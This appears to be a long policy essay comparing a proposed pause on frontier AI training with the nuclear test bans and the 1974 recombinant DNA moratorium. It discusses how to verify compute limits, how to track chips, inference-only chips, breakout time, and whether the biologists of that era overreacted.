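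*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) lists what makes a treaty's verification strong, including how much access inspectors have, whether the parties or an independent body carry out the checks, and whether inspections are automatic or on request. The two test bans differ a good deal on these measures. Under the 1990 protocol, the parties inspected each other and had more inspection rights when a test's planned yield was higher. The 1996 treaty created an independent organisation whose inspectors would need approval for each visit.

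Inspectors with deeper access might ask for data on a site's chips, networks and workloads to confirm that a training run stayed below a limit. Daley warns that a rival could infer from such data how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, or which sites do military work. He thinks the rules should let the inspected side confirm what the inspectors collected and kept, but he calls it conjecture whether anyone could do this against a determined state.

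### Finding the chips

The usual reply to the detection objection is to monitor chips instead of training runs. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group concerned with human extinction, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the job into three parts: monitoring chips at known sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They expect monitoring to work at known sites because inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. They think governments can track new chips because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones. Finding hidden chips is the weakest part of this approach. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), tracking new production also appears considerably easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold.

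Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch had matched only 15% of the chips to a physical site, but it was looking only for large sites.

Satellites can find a large site by its cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers, which look unusual beside a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They caution that their detection threshold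 of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that an owner who deliberately hides a site might conceal more chips. Intelligence agencies might also find smaller sites.

### How long a hidden run would take

Whether these gaps matter depends on the limit. Suppose that a chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second throughout a run. That is half the rate the 2025 treaty drafters assume for an H100, which allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data. One chip would then complete about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP a day, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would take

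10^24 ÷ (4.3 × 10^19) ≈ 23,000 chip-days

A cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 23 days, while a 10^26 FLOP run would take 100,000 chips the same time.

Proposed limits span this whole range. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues argue for 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose 10^25 in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Andrea Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10^27 in separate 2025 proposals. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty had used 10^24.

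| Limit | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 231 days | 23 days | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 years | 231 days | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 63 years | 6.3 years | 231 days | 23 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 630 years | 63 years | 6.3 years | 231 days |

Hiding a run of 10^24 FLOP is easy. A thousand chips need about a megawatt, and few satellite analysts would notice the building. A hundred chips, worth about $3 million at 2025 prices, would fit in a container and reach the limit in under eight months. Hiding a run of 10^26 FLOP would be much harder. A thousand chips would need more than six years. Ten thousand chips would need about seven and a half months, but satellites start to find sites reliably at roughly that size. A hundred thousand chips would draw about 100 megawatts, as much as some 80,000 American homes.

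A developer could also split a run among several small sites. Ten sites of 1,000 chips would each be too small for satellites to find. Delays in passing data between them would slow the run, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect training over slow connections to improve.

Very large declared sites create the opposite problem. They could exceed a low limit within hours, so monthly inspections would be no use. Some proposals therefore limit computing speed as well as total computation. Miotti and colleagues would allow no site above 10^19 FLOP per second, and at that speed a site would take more than three years to reach their limit of 10^27 FLOP.

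AI inspectors also have a time advantage that test-ban monitors never had. A seismic station records a nuclear test after it is over. If inspectors find a three-month training run in its second week, they can stop it, leaving the developer with an unfinished model.

Small secret training runs are the easiest to hide, and they are also the least dangerous while existing models remain in use. A run at 10^24 FLOP, for example, would produce a model weaker than those already available. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian told the science magazine Nautilus that any discussion of verification has to start with the size of violation that matters. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A hidden site with 10,000 similar chips would need roughly ten times as long, or 40 to 60 months.

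Better algorithms would shorten the time the hidden site needs. At the threefold yearly gain that the treaty drafters cite, two more years of progress would let it match Astra in four to seven months. Nuclear tests have become easier to detect since 1958, because instruments improved while the energy released by a kiloton stayed the same. An AI agreement that did not restrict algorithmic research would become harder to enforce over time.

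Inspectors may be able to infer a better algorithm from a model's performance, even though they cannot see the algorithm itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computation. This works only for models that outsiders can test, so it would miss progress by a government that kept both the method and the model secret.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can reach frontier performance without further training if its operator uses more computation to run it, for instance by having it reason at length or try a problem many times. Even a system that detected every training run would not detect this improvement.

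### Chips that cannot train new models

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which run existing models. Owners would gradually retire the training chips they already have. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, suggested to Nautilus that the pause might last ten years.

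Such chips are feasible because running a model and training it make different demands on hardware. Generating text needs a lot of memory and little arithmetic, so an ordinary GPU uses only a few per cent of its arithmetic capacity for it (Yuan and Long, *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, 2026). A designer can leave out much of that capacity, and other operations that training requires, without making the chip bad at running models.

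A more radical design builds one model permanently into the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, from the Toronto start-up Taalas, which contains a small Meta model. The company claims that it generates text about 74 times as fast as one of Nvidia's chips, though no independent test had confirmed this when AI Central wrote. The HC1 can still load small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, which would have to be trained elsewhere. Such a chip is normally a poor investment because better models soon make it obsolete, but a pause would remove that drawback.

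Under this plan, everyone could use AI, but no new chip could train a frontier model. Inspectors would have fewer sites to search because governments could enforce the plan at a few factories and suppliers. In Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen note that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that each machine takes twenty trucks and three cargo planes to ship.

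Amir doubts that control over chips works as well as this suggests. The Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei within a year of Washington restricting chip exports. Fithian concedes that China has come closest to building the whole supply chain at home, but says it still needs parts from abroad. He thinks a determined superpower could be slowed but not easily stopped. The working paper therefore assumes that both the United States and China want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has.

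The plan also depends on a census of existing chips. Eichengreen and his co-authors admit that countries might not sustain a pause if the census isn't thorough enough, and that owners of approved models could become privileged monopolists. Fithian expects a census to find nearly all the chips because expensive equipment leaves records of sale and tax deductions. That argument holds for companies that obey tax law but is much weaker for a government hiding its own chips.

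### A margin of time

An agreement can tolerate imperfect detection if cheaters need a long time to gain anything. The online proposal to model an AI pause on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relies on this. The deal aimed to keep Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to get a bomb, at a year or more. The AI version would hold development at a point where even a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to build a dangerous system. The range is that long because forecasts of AI progress are unreliable, and a planned margin of three years might turn out to be one.

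Breakout time is a better basis for a limit than the ability to detect every violation. It also shows how strict a safe limit might have to be. Each new model helps researchers build the next, so the last steps towards a dangerous system would go faster than the earlier ones. The author thinks fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away, and therefore favours destroying the most capable existing models, including GPT-6.

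By the author's figures, that might not be enough. Destroying private models cannot push anyone back beyond the best open models, which are six to eight months behind the private ones. Adding that lag to the one or two years gives a margin of about a year and a half to a little over two and a half years, so part of the range falls below the target. Governments could also lengthen the margin by restricting chips. The Iran deal had an easier starting point, since Iran did not yet have a bomb.

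The margin also shrinks during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause between two countries, assumes that each country's total computing power doubles every six months even while both stop improving their models. Each then needs less time to overtake the other in secret. In the main example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of the pause, but under six months after two years. Monitoring has to become more thorough as the time to respond falls, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

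These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts because they depend on assumed national payoffs and an invented scenario. They still give a practical reason to follow Panda and McKeon's advice to prepare early, since cheaper monitoring could make an agreement last a year longer. They also suggest an advantage of a hardwired pause over a cap on training runs. Gan's margin shrinks because training-capable computing power keeps growing while the models do not advance. Halting the production of training chips would remove that growth, although secret progress in algorithms would still reduce the margin.

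## One class of experiment against a general-purpose technology

A hardwired pause would let everyone keep running today's models but stop people from getting better ones. Critics say the historical comparisons fail here. The biologists of 1974 put off two types of experiment, and a test ban forbids explosions, which almost nobody now wants for peaceful purposes. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, doctors, companies, armies and criminals can all use the same model, so a government that stops a more powerful one also gives up whatever good it would have done.

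### Two articles against the nuclear comparison

Klyman and Piliero (2024) make the most concrete version of this objection in *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argue that a clear line separates peaceful from military uses of nuclear technology. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States relies on this in energy agreements with nearly 50 countries. In AI, they write, "no narrow capability or 'mode'" distinguishes the harmful systems. A model that helps chemists find drug compounds could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear line is less clear than they suggest, since France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, but it is far clearer than any line in AI.

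In their AI Frontiers essay, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons in three ways. They say it has a broader range of uses, needs no scarce ingredient like plutonium, and gains strategic value gradually, whereas even one old bomb transforms a state's position.

Both articles are mainly about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and neither discusses a test ban. The point about ingredients matters little for the test bans, because the parties to the 1963 treaty went on producing plutonium. It does matter for a compute cap, which inspectors would enforce by tracking chips. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

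An AI pause is closer to the test bans than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the test bans limited how far states that already had the bomb could improve it, and a pause would also stop improvement. But a pause would require developers to give up more. Klyman and Piliero note that AI's advantages do not level off, while a superpower with thousands of warheads had little to gain from a bigger one.

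One of Klyman and Piliero's arguments ends up supporting a pause on training. Once a developer has released a model, they write, little can stop it spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. They conclude that governments should restrain behaviour instead, as when Presidents Obama and Xi pledged in 2015 not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. But if nobody can control a model after its release, the best time to act is before anyone has trained it. Klyman and Piliero partly accept this, conceding that governments can control the supply of advanced chips and suggesting that states could notify one another of large training runs.

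AI's breadth, which Panda and LaRoche also stress, weakens the comparison with the test bans most. The bans did not restrict reactors or nuclear medicine. Still, Klyman and Piliero describe a distinction between reactors and bombs, and no similar distinction separated civilian from military nuclear explosions.

### Nuclear explosions for canals and gas stores

For about thirty years, governments wanted to use some nuclear explosions for engineering. The American programme, Plowshare, began in 1957, and the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* counts 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. Most of the plans involved moving earth on a huge scale. According to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter on the history of underground tests, a canal through Panama would have taken about 250 explosions with a total yield of 120 megatons. The Soviet Union set off many more, and *The Soviet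 program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) counts 122 between 1965 and 1988. More than half were used to hollow out storage caverns in salt or to map deep rock with seismic waves.

The 1974 treaty left peaceful nuclear explosions to a companion treaty, which followed in 1976. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* contains the companion treaty's full text. Because nobody could tell a peaceful device from a weapon, the negotiators classified explosions by location. Every explosion at a declared weapons test site counted as a weapon test, and every explosion elsewhere had to serve a peaceful application, which the state had to announce at least 90 days before placing the device. The 150-kiloton limit applied to both kinds, so a government gained no extra yield by calling a weapon test a civil project. Groups of explosions could reach 1,500 kilotons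 in total, but only if the other side could measure each blast, and American observers gained the right to lower instruments into Soviet shafts.

The limit hardly touched Soviet practice, since most of the devices yielded between 2 and 20 kilotons. It would have ruled out the Panama plan, whose explosions averaged

120,000 ÷ 250 = 480 kilotons

By 1976, however, the Americans had found no civil use for nuclear explosions that was both feasible and worth the money, and they had no experiments planned. The Soviet programme had ended by the time the companion treaty took effect in 1990, so the treaty's observers never monitored a civil explosion.

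A shared limit does not work at zero, because any civil explosion would then give one state a test that the treaty denied to the rest. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the 1996 negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts how China held out for an exemption for civil explosions. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy could not "abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". Iran proposed letting the parties approve individual explosions by a four-fifths vote if the applicant demonstrated a real civilian benefit. Several delegations liked this because they expected nobody would ever meet the conditions. Campaigners then pointed out that weapons laboratories could keep designing devices in an attempt to meet them. Delegates also remembered that India had described its 1974 nuclear explosion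 as peaceful.

The final treaty bans civil nuclear explosions. Under a compromise that Canada worked out with China, any party may ask a review conference to reconsider the ban, but permitting such explosions would require a consensus at the conference and a second consensus to amend the treaty.

The 1996 negotiators could not separate useful nuclear explosions from dangerous ones, so they banned both, which is unreasonable according to the general-purpose objection. They did so over the protests of China, a developing country that wanted to keep the option of civil explosions. But the two states that had tried civil explosions had already abandoned them, so China gave up a speculative benefit, whereas customers already pay AI companies tens of billions of dollars a year. The precedent shows that governments will sometimes give up benefits they cannot separate from a danger when those benefits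 are small.

The test ban comparison is more useful on exceptions. The 2025 treaty drafts would let an agency approve training above the limit for purposes such as medicine. If the resulting model could also do other work, the exception would have the same weakness that delegates saw in Iran's proposal. Drafters could avoid this by applying one limit regardless of the declared purpose, as the 1976 treaty did, and adding a review clause like the one in the 1996 treaty so that the parties could revisit the ban.

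### A broad method with a few deferred uses

The objection is weaker against the recombinant DNA moratorium, because it compares part of one field with the whole of another. Recombinant DNA was also a general method. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that it "promises to revolutionize the practice of molecular biology" and expected practical uses, though none existed yet. Researchers had used it to put frog and fruit-fly DNA into bacteria before the 1974 letter, whose signatories asked only for care with such work. The deferred experiments should be compared with a set of training runs, and recombinant DNA as a whole with AI.

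The biologists could single out the dangerous experiments because they knew in advance whether a piece of DNA came from a tumour virus or carried the gene for a toxin. AI developers can leave material about weapons out of the training data, but a model that has learned chemistry from textbooks may work out some of it anyway, and developers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it after training.

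When the Asilomar organisers knew too little about the materials in an experiment, they judged the risk by novelty. They were stricter about random fragments of DNA from warm-blooded animals, which might contain unknown viruses, than about purified DNA with a known and harmless function, whatever its source. They admitted that nobody could foresee every future experiment and proposed annual workshops to reassess the dangers. A line based on novelty is easier to apply to AI.

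### A line drawn by size

Pause supporters also treat novelty as a warning sign, and they measure it by a model's power or the size of its training run. PauseAI (2024) asks governments to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *The Closing Window*, would let people keep running existing models and train new ones that are small or limited to narrow, safe subjects. He would restrict training rather than use because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and because no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would still have to confirm that a permitted run was what its owner claimed, and Scher acknowledges that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

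Barnett's line works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters to train and the models developers can train below the limit stay harmless. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build another that would, or do either after modification. By that definition, and given Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings in 2026, it is doubtful that every existing model is safe to keep in use. If one of them is already dangerous, governments would have to monitor its use as well as new training, and the promise that everyone could keep today's benefits would be much harder to honour.

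Better algorithms might also weaken the limit much faster than the treaty drafters' threefold yearly gain implies. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain from threefold to sixtyfold. At the sixtyfold rate, developers could match Grok 4's capability under a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eighteen months instead of almost six years.

Critics reply that size is the wrong measure. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of RAND, compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then simulated fraud, disinformation, deepfake and voice-cloning campaigns, based on real cases, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ten older Nvidia chips, which sell second-hand for a few thousand dollars in all, could run any of the campaigns. Ordinary jobs such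 as predicting protein structures or transcribing customers' calls each needed more computation than the campaigns did. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop this ordinary work first.

Puri concedes that nobody has fully proven that models this small can carry out the campaigns. The simulations also concern harms such as fraud and the computation needed to run a model. They are good evidence against regulating all AI danger by computation, but they do not show whether limiting the largest training runs would prevent a loss of control.

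According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), training computation predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how companies distribute a model and how widely people adopt it. This is a fair criticism of a rule about products on sale, but it matters less to people who fear that a model could escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company used it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) contrasts Sara Hooker's view, that compute thresholds are poor proxies for risk, with proposals to combine them with more direct measures of risk.

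Under one such proposal, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), training computation would set the minimum level of restriction, and tests of dangerous capabilities could raise it. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which governments would pause AI when their safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. The Asilomar organisers also combined size and hazard, applying their 10-litre limit only to cultures able to make harmful products.

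Al Ramiah and colleagues defend a plain compute limit because, they argue, tests miss dangers nobody has thought to test for. They call computation a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" proxy and would adjust the limit over time using tests of general ability. Supporters of a pause therefore need size only to separate models that people have some experience with from models that nobody has seen, not dangerous models from useful ones, and they accept that the limit will cover some harmless models.

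### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Puri's simulations already support the critics' case on fraud and propaganda. A pause on frontier training would do little about the propaganda that worried the signatories of the 2023 letter.

Researchers could directly test a proposed limit on training computation for help with biological weapons or for AI that automates AI research. They would take models from below the limit, remove the safeguards, give each model plenty of computation for reasoning, and see whether any could do the dangerous tasks. One success would show that the limit was too high. Repeating the test each year would show how fast the dangerous capabilities were moving down to smaller training runs. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) modestly supports using size. In two families of open models, the extra danger from removing safeguards grew with model size, though the study estimated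 dangerous knowledge from harmless questions. However, Kimi K2.5 roughly matched the older Grok 4 with far less training computation, so size is a poor guide when models come from different dates.

The benefits need measuring as well. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that open models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most business uses, crime and core military functions, and argue that controls on the frontier would therefore achieve little. If they are right, a pause would also sacrifice few benefits, because most users could do without the next model. An opponent can claim that a pause would sacrifice large benefits and prevent little harm only if larger models add a lot to good uses and very little to bad ones. Researchers could check this by measuring how much more the newest model helps scientists and doctors than the previous one did, and how much more it helps people attempting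 simulated attacks.

Better forecasts of capability would help most, since Scher and colleagues settled for limiting computation only because they lacked them. Developers could test such forecasts by publishing a model's predicted scores on dangerous tasks before each large training run and comparing them with the results. If the forecasts proved reliable, a treaty could forbid the runs likely to produce dangerous skills and allow other large runs, much as the Asilomar biologists chose experiments based on what they expected them to create.

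## Whether an identified harm is needed to start a pause

Better forecasts might show which training runs are dangerous, but governments would still have to act before anything had gone wrong. Critics of the Asilomar and test ban comparisons doubt that governments would, because they think earlier restraint was a response to a known danger, while AI has had no event that forces anyone to act.

Panda and LaRoche predict that without an identified harm, politicians will struggle to win lasting public support for controls. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2023 that AI may well fail in new ways that call for new controls, but that there is little point in designing them before anyone knows much about the failures.

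Both uses treat the precedents as alike, but the biologists stopped before the new technique had hurt anyone, while the first test ban came nine years after a test had poisoned people.

### What the biologists feared in 1974

The first worry was about one experiment, Berg's plan to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* explains why the plan shocked some colleagues. SV40 seemed harmless in monkeys, but it caused tumours in mice and hamsters and had turned human cells cancerous in the test tube. If the altered bacteria escaped, settled in people's guts and kept multiplying, they might cause cancers that nobody would notice for years.

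Biologists could check whether the bacteria survived in the gut, whether viral DNA got out of them into animal cells, and whether it caused tumours. In 1974 they did not have the answers. Berg told Discover that the colleagues he gathered at MIT that spring concluded they "didn't really know if there is any danger". In Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Baltimore, who had set aside his own polio studies, says "ignorance led to fear".

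The fear alone did not produce a moratorium. Pollack had raised it by the summer of 1971, but this only led Berg to drop his own experiment. In January 1973 nearly 100 scientists discussed laboratory hazards at an earlier Asilomar meeting and left thinking they could control the risks. Cohen and Boyer then made the method easy. Berg said it was now possible "for anybody to do anything", and the call for a moratorium followed the next year.

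Asimov's essay on biorisk draws a general test from this history, which is whether a new technology would remove something that currently keeps people safe. In the early 1970s, that protection was the difficulty of joining DNA from different organisms. A pause that starts when such a protection disappears doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. Anthropic's warning of June 2026 fits the test fairly well, because AI that builds its own successors would remove the need for human researchers, which is one of the limits on how fast AI improves. The 2023 letter fits less well, because its signatories listed many worries, from propaganda to the loss of control over civilisation, but didn't say which protection the next model after GPT-4 would remove.

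The biologists were also worried about a near-term danger. Grace found almost no sign that the Asilomar participants prepared for distant risks, and Baltimore told her that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The moratorium is therefore a good precedent for stopping experiments that laboratories are about to do, but a weaker one for stopping work because of a system that might exist in fifteen years. Most people worried about AI were looking that far ahead when Grace wrote in 2015.

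### Fallout and the 1963 treaty

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. The wind carried fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. The US Navy evacuated more than 200 islanders. A month after the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear testing.

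Fallout also reached people who lived far from any test. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, fell on pasture and passed into cows' milk, and children's bodies stored it in their bones and teeth as they store calcium. From 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth, eventually about 300,000, and in 1961 they reported that strontium levels in the teeth were rising. Even parents who lived far from the tests now had a personal reason to want them to stop.

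However, strontium in a tooth measures exposure, and nobody could identify a particular child it had made ill. Scientists publicly disagreed about whether worldwide fallout would cause many thousands of cancers or very few. The *Lucky Dragon*'s crew and the islanders were clear victims, but the danger that worried most of the public was an estimate, like the danger that worried the biologists at Asilomar.

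The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came close to nuclear war. In an essay translated by Minval, Panda and LaRoche describe how an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both more willing to make agreements after the crisis. The following July, American, Soviet and British negotiators finished the partial test ban in less than two weeks.

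The objection therefore fits the 1963 treaty well, though the harm took a long time to have its effect. The three powers began an informal halt to testing in November 1958, while they negotiated, and it lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A month later the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Public alarm about fallout was at least as strong by then as in 1958, so an identified harm can start a pause without being enough to keep it going.

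Fallout also shaped the 1963 treaty, which banned the tests that spread it but allowed underground ones. Once fallout declined, the public lost much of its interest in a complete ban. This matters for supporters of an AI pause who are waiting for a disaster. A large AI cyberattack would probably lead to rules about cyberattacks, and a cap on training runs might then be as hard to win as a comprehensive test ban was after the treaty.

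The later nuclear agreements don't fit well with the objection that a pause needs an identified harm to start. No accident preceded the 1974 agreement to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union were already negotiating regularly about weapons and agreed on one more limit.

### How biologists tested the fear

The recombinant DNA case was different because biologists could find out whether they were right. They did so after the moratorium, which ended before they had published the main experiments. Containment rules protected people during the testing.

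The first question was whether *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that nearly everyone used, could live in people. In June 1975 two British microbiologists reported that when they fed it to human subjects, it disappeared from the gut within days. Two years later specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review attempts to make K-12 dangerous by giving it genes that help other strains cause disease. The attempts had failed, and the specialists concluded that biologists could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by inserting DNA.

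The best-known test addressed the tumour-virus fear. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice in tiny doses and causes tumours in rodents, because even a slight leak of viral DNA from the bacteria should show up as an infection. Their team put the whole polyoma genome into weakened K-12 in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. They gave mice the bacteria by mouth and by injection, then looked for signs of infection. The bacteria did not infect the mice. Some injected preparations that carried two copies of the viral genome joined end to end did infect mice, but far less efficiently than the virus itself. The results appeared in *Science* in March 1979.

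Grist reports that the historian Susan Wright did not accept this as a fair test and accused NIH scientists of designing it to reassure the public. She quotes a transcript in which scientists planning the tests avoided known human pathogens because using them would look bad, although using them made more scientific sense. One scientist called this "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also says that some test animals developed tumours and that no major journal published the disturbing results. Her claim about publication looks too strong, since *Science* printed the team's tumour tests in hamsters in September 1979. Her charge about the design is harder to dismiss, because people who want to get back to work have a reason to choose a test they expect to pass, as do AI companies that design their own safety tests.

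The NIH relaxed its rules as results came in. It made a major revision to the guidelines in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. According to the library note on *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*, by the NIH's director at the time, the version released in January 1979 greatly eased the requirements for the E. coli strain K-12. In January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, and in 1981 it made the guidelines voluntary.

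Experience counted as evidence too. In February 1978 Berg drafted an update to his 1974 letter, which he never published, saying that more than 250 studies had produced no indication of harm. A record like that is weaker evidence than it sounds. If *n* independent trials produce no accident, the highest accident rate *p* that they fail to rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, is given by

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or roughly *p* = 3 ÷ *n*

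If 250 studies produce no accident, the risk could still be as high as about 1.2% per study (the 95% upper limit), which would be alarming if the accident were an epidemic. A slow-developing cancer would also have gone unnoticed by 1978. The polyoma experiment and the feeding studies mattered because they tested how an accident would happen, rather than relying on the absence of past accidents. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) cites "literally millions of experiments" without a documented hazard to public health, which lowers the limit to a few in a million per experiment.

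AI's record is much shorter. The 2025 treaty drafters counted at most about 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. If none of them had done serious damage, the same formula would still allow a 3% chance of disaster per model. The formula also assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones. K-12 was the same organism in every laboratory, so a good result in one applied to the others, whereas each new frontier model differs from those in the record and is more capable.

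Researchers can still learn a good deal about AI by testing it as Rowe and Martin did, under conditions as favourable to disaster as possible. For instance, they can remove a model's safeguards and check whether the containment holds. If it fails, they have identified a hazard before it harms anyone, but if it holds, the result applies only to that model.

### Whether the biologists overreacted

Opponents of an AI pause can use the DNA precedent to argue that the moratorium was a mistake, because the dangerous bacteria never appeared, and that an AI pause would repeat it.

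Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, seems a likely person to argue this, but his two 2023 articles against the pause letter mention neither the moratorium nor Asilomar. In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause'*, Bailey (2023) wrote that people advance through trial and error and are terrible at foresight. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023), from the magazine's July issue, begins with failed prophecies. In 1963 Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. Paul Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of deaths from famine in the 1970s, and others forecast mass extinctions and the collapse of the oil supply.

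These examples are weak evidence about AI. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to add it to the list. Russell put the chance of survival at 25%, so survival doesn't prove him wrong. He gave those odds a few months after a crisis in which, by Panda and LaRoche's account, Washington and Moscow were one or two decisions away from nuclear war. A forecast can also fail because people dealt with the danger, as when farmers planted higher-yielding crops and averted some of the famine Ehrlich expected.

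Bailey's case for trial and error is stronger, and the biologists' experience partly supports it. They learned that recombinant DNA was safe largely by working with it, but they worked behind barriers, started with the experiments they thought least dangerous, and ruled out a few in which a mistake might have done too much harm. Bailey exaggerates in reading the 2023 letter as a demand for "nearly perfect foresight", though the letter did ask for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt".

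An earlier Reason post, *Another Pointless Human Gene-Editing Moratorium*, does make the overreaction argument. Written against a proposal to hold off from using CRISPR gene editing on patients, it complains that biotechnology was "born precautionary" and says that gene-splicing has since produced hundreds of billions of modified organisms without significant downsides. It also quotes Burke Zimmerman's 1984 book *Biofuture*, which doubted whether even the guidelines had been necessary. The post blames the Asilomar process for attracting activists who then fought the technology for years.

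Watson, who had signed the letter, had said much the same at the time. He called himself a "jackass" for signing, and in 1977 he described the affair as "hopelessly overblown" and compared it with the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. At the conference, he and Lederberg warned that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring police into the laboratory, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

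On the facts Watson won. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that, by overwhelming agreement, the people who had thought there was no risk at all were right. But being unable to measure a risk in 1975 was not a reason to think it was zero. Grace makes the point that scientists who urged caution need not have thought disaster likely. A small chance of a very large loss can justify precautions that will probably turn out to be unnecessary. Caution is worth its cost when

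*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *e* the share of the harm that the precautions would prevent, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of the precautions. With *p* at 1% and *e* at one half, the harm need only be more than 200 times the cost. A seven-month delay to two types of experiment was a low cost, and an epidemic of cancer would have been an enormous harm.

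The value of *e* deserves more attention than either side gives it. Biologists later found that the weakened *E. coli* was hardier than they had believed. Grace also imagines a laboratory from which organisms escape once a month, and precautions that halve the rate. The precautions halve the problem if the organisms cause stomach aches, but only delay the disaster by a month if the first escape would destroy civilisation. Similarly, if AI development is approaching a single irreversible disaster, a six-month pause delays it by six months and gives people that time to learn about safety.

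Critics can also argue that the harm went beyond the seven-month delay. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, and Berg, who spent years fighting such proposals, told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Berg and Singer also complained that regulators still held genetically engineered crops to stricter standards than crops from traditional breeding, whose genetic changes are less well understood. They blamed the early debate's focus on the novelty of the technique. The crop rules are the best evidence for the overreaction argument because they outlasted the fears behind them by decades. An AI pause that uses novelty to decide what to restrict could also lead to rules that last too long.

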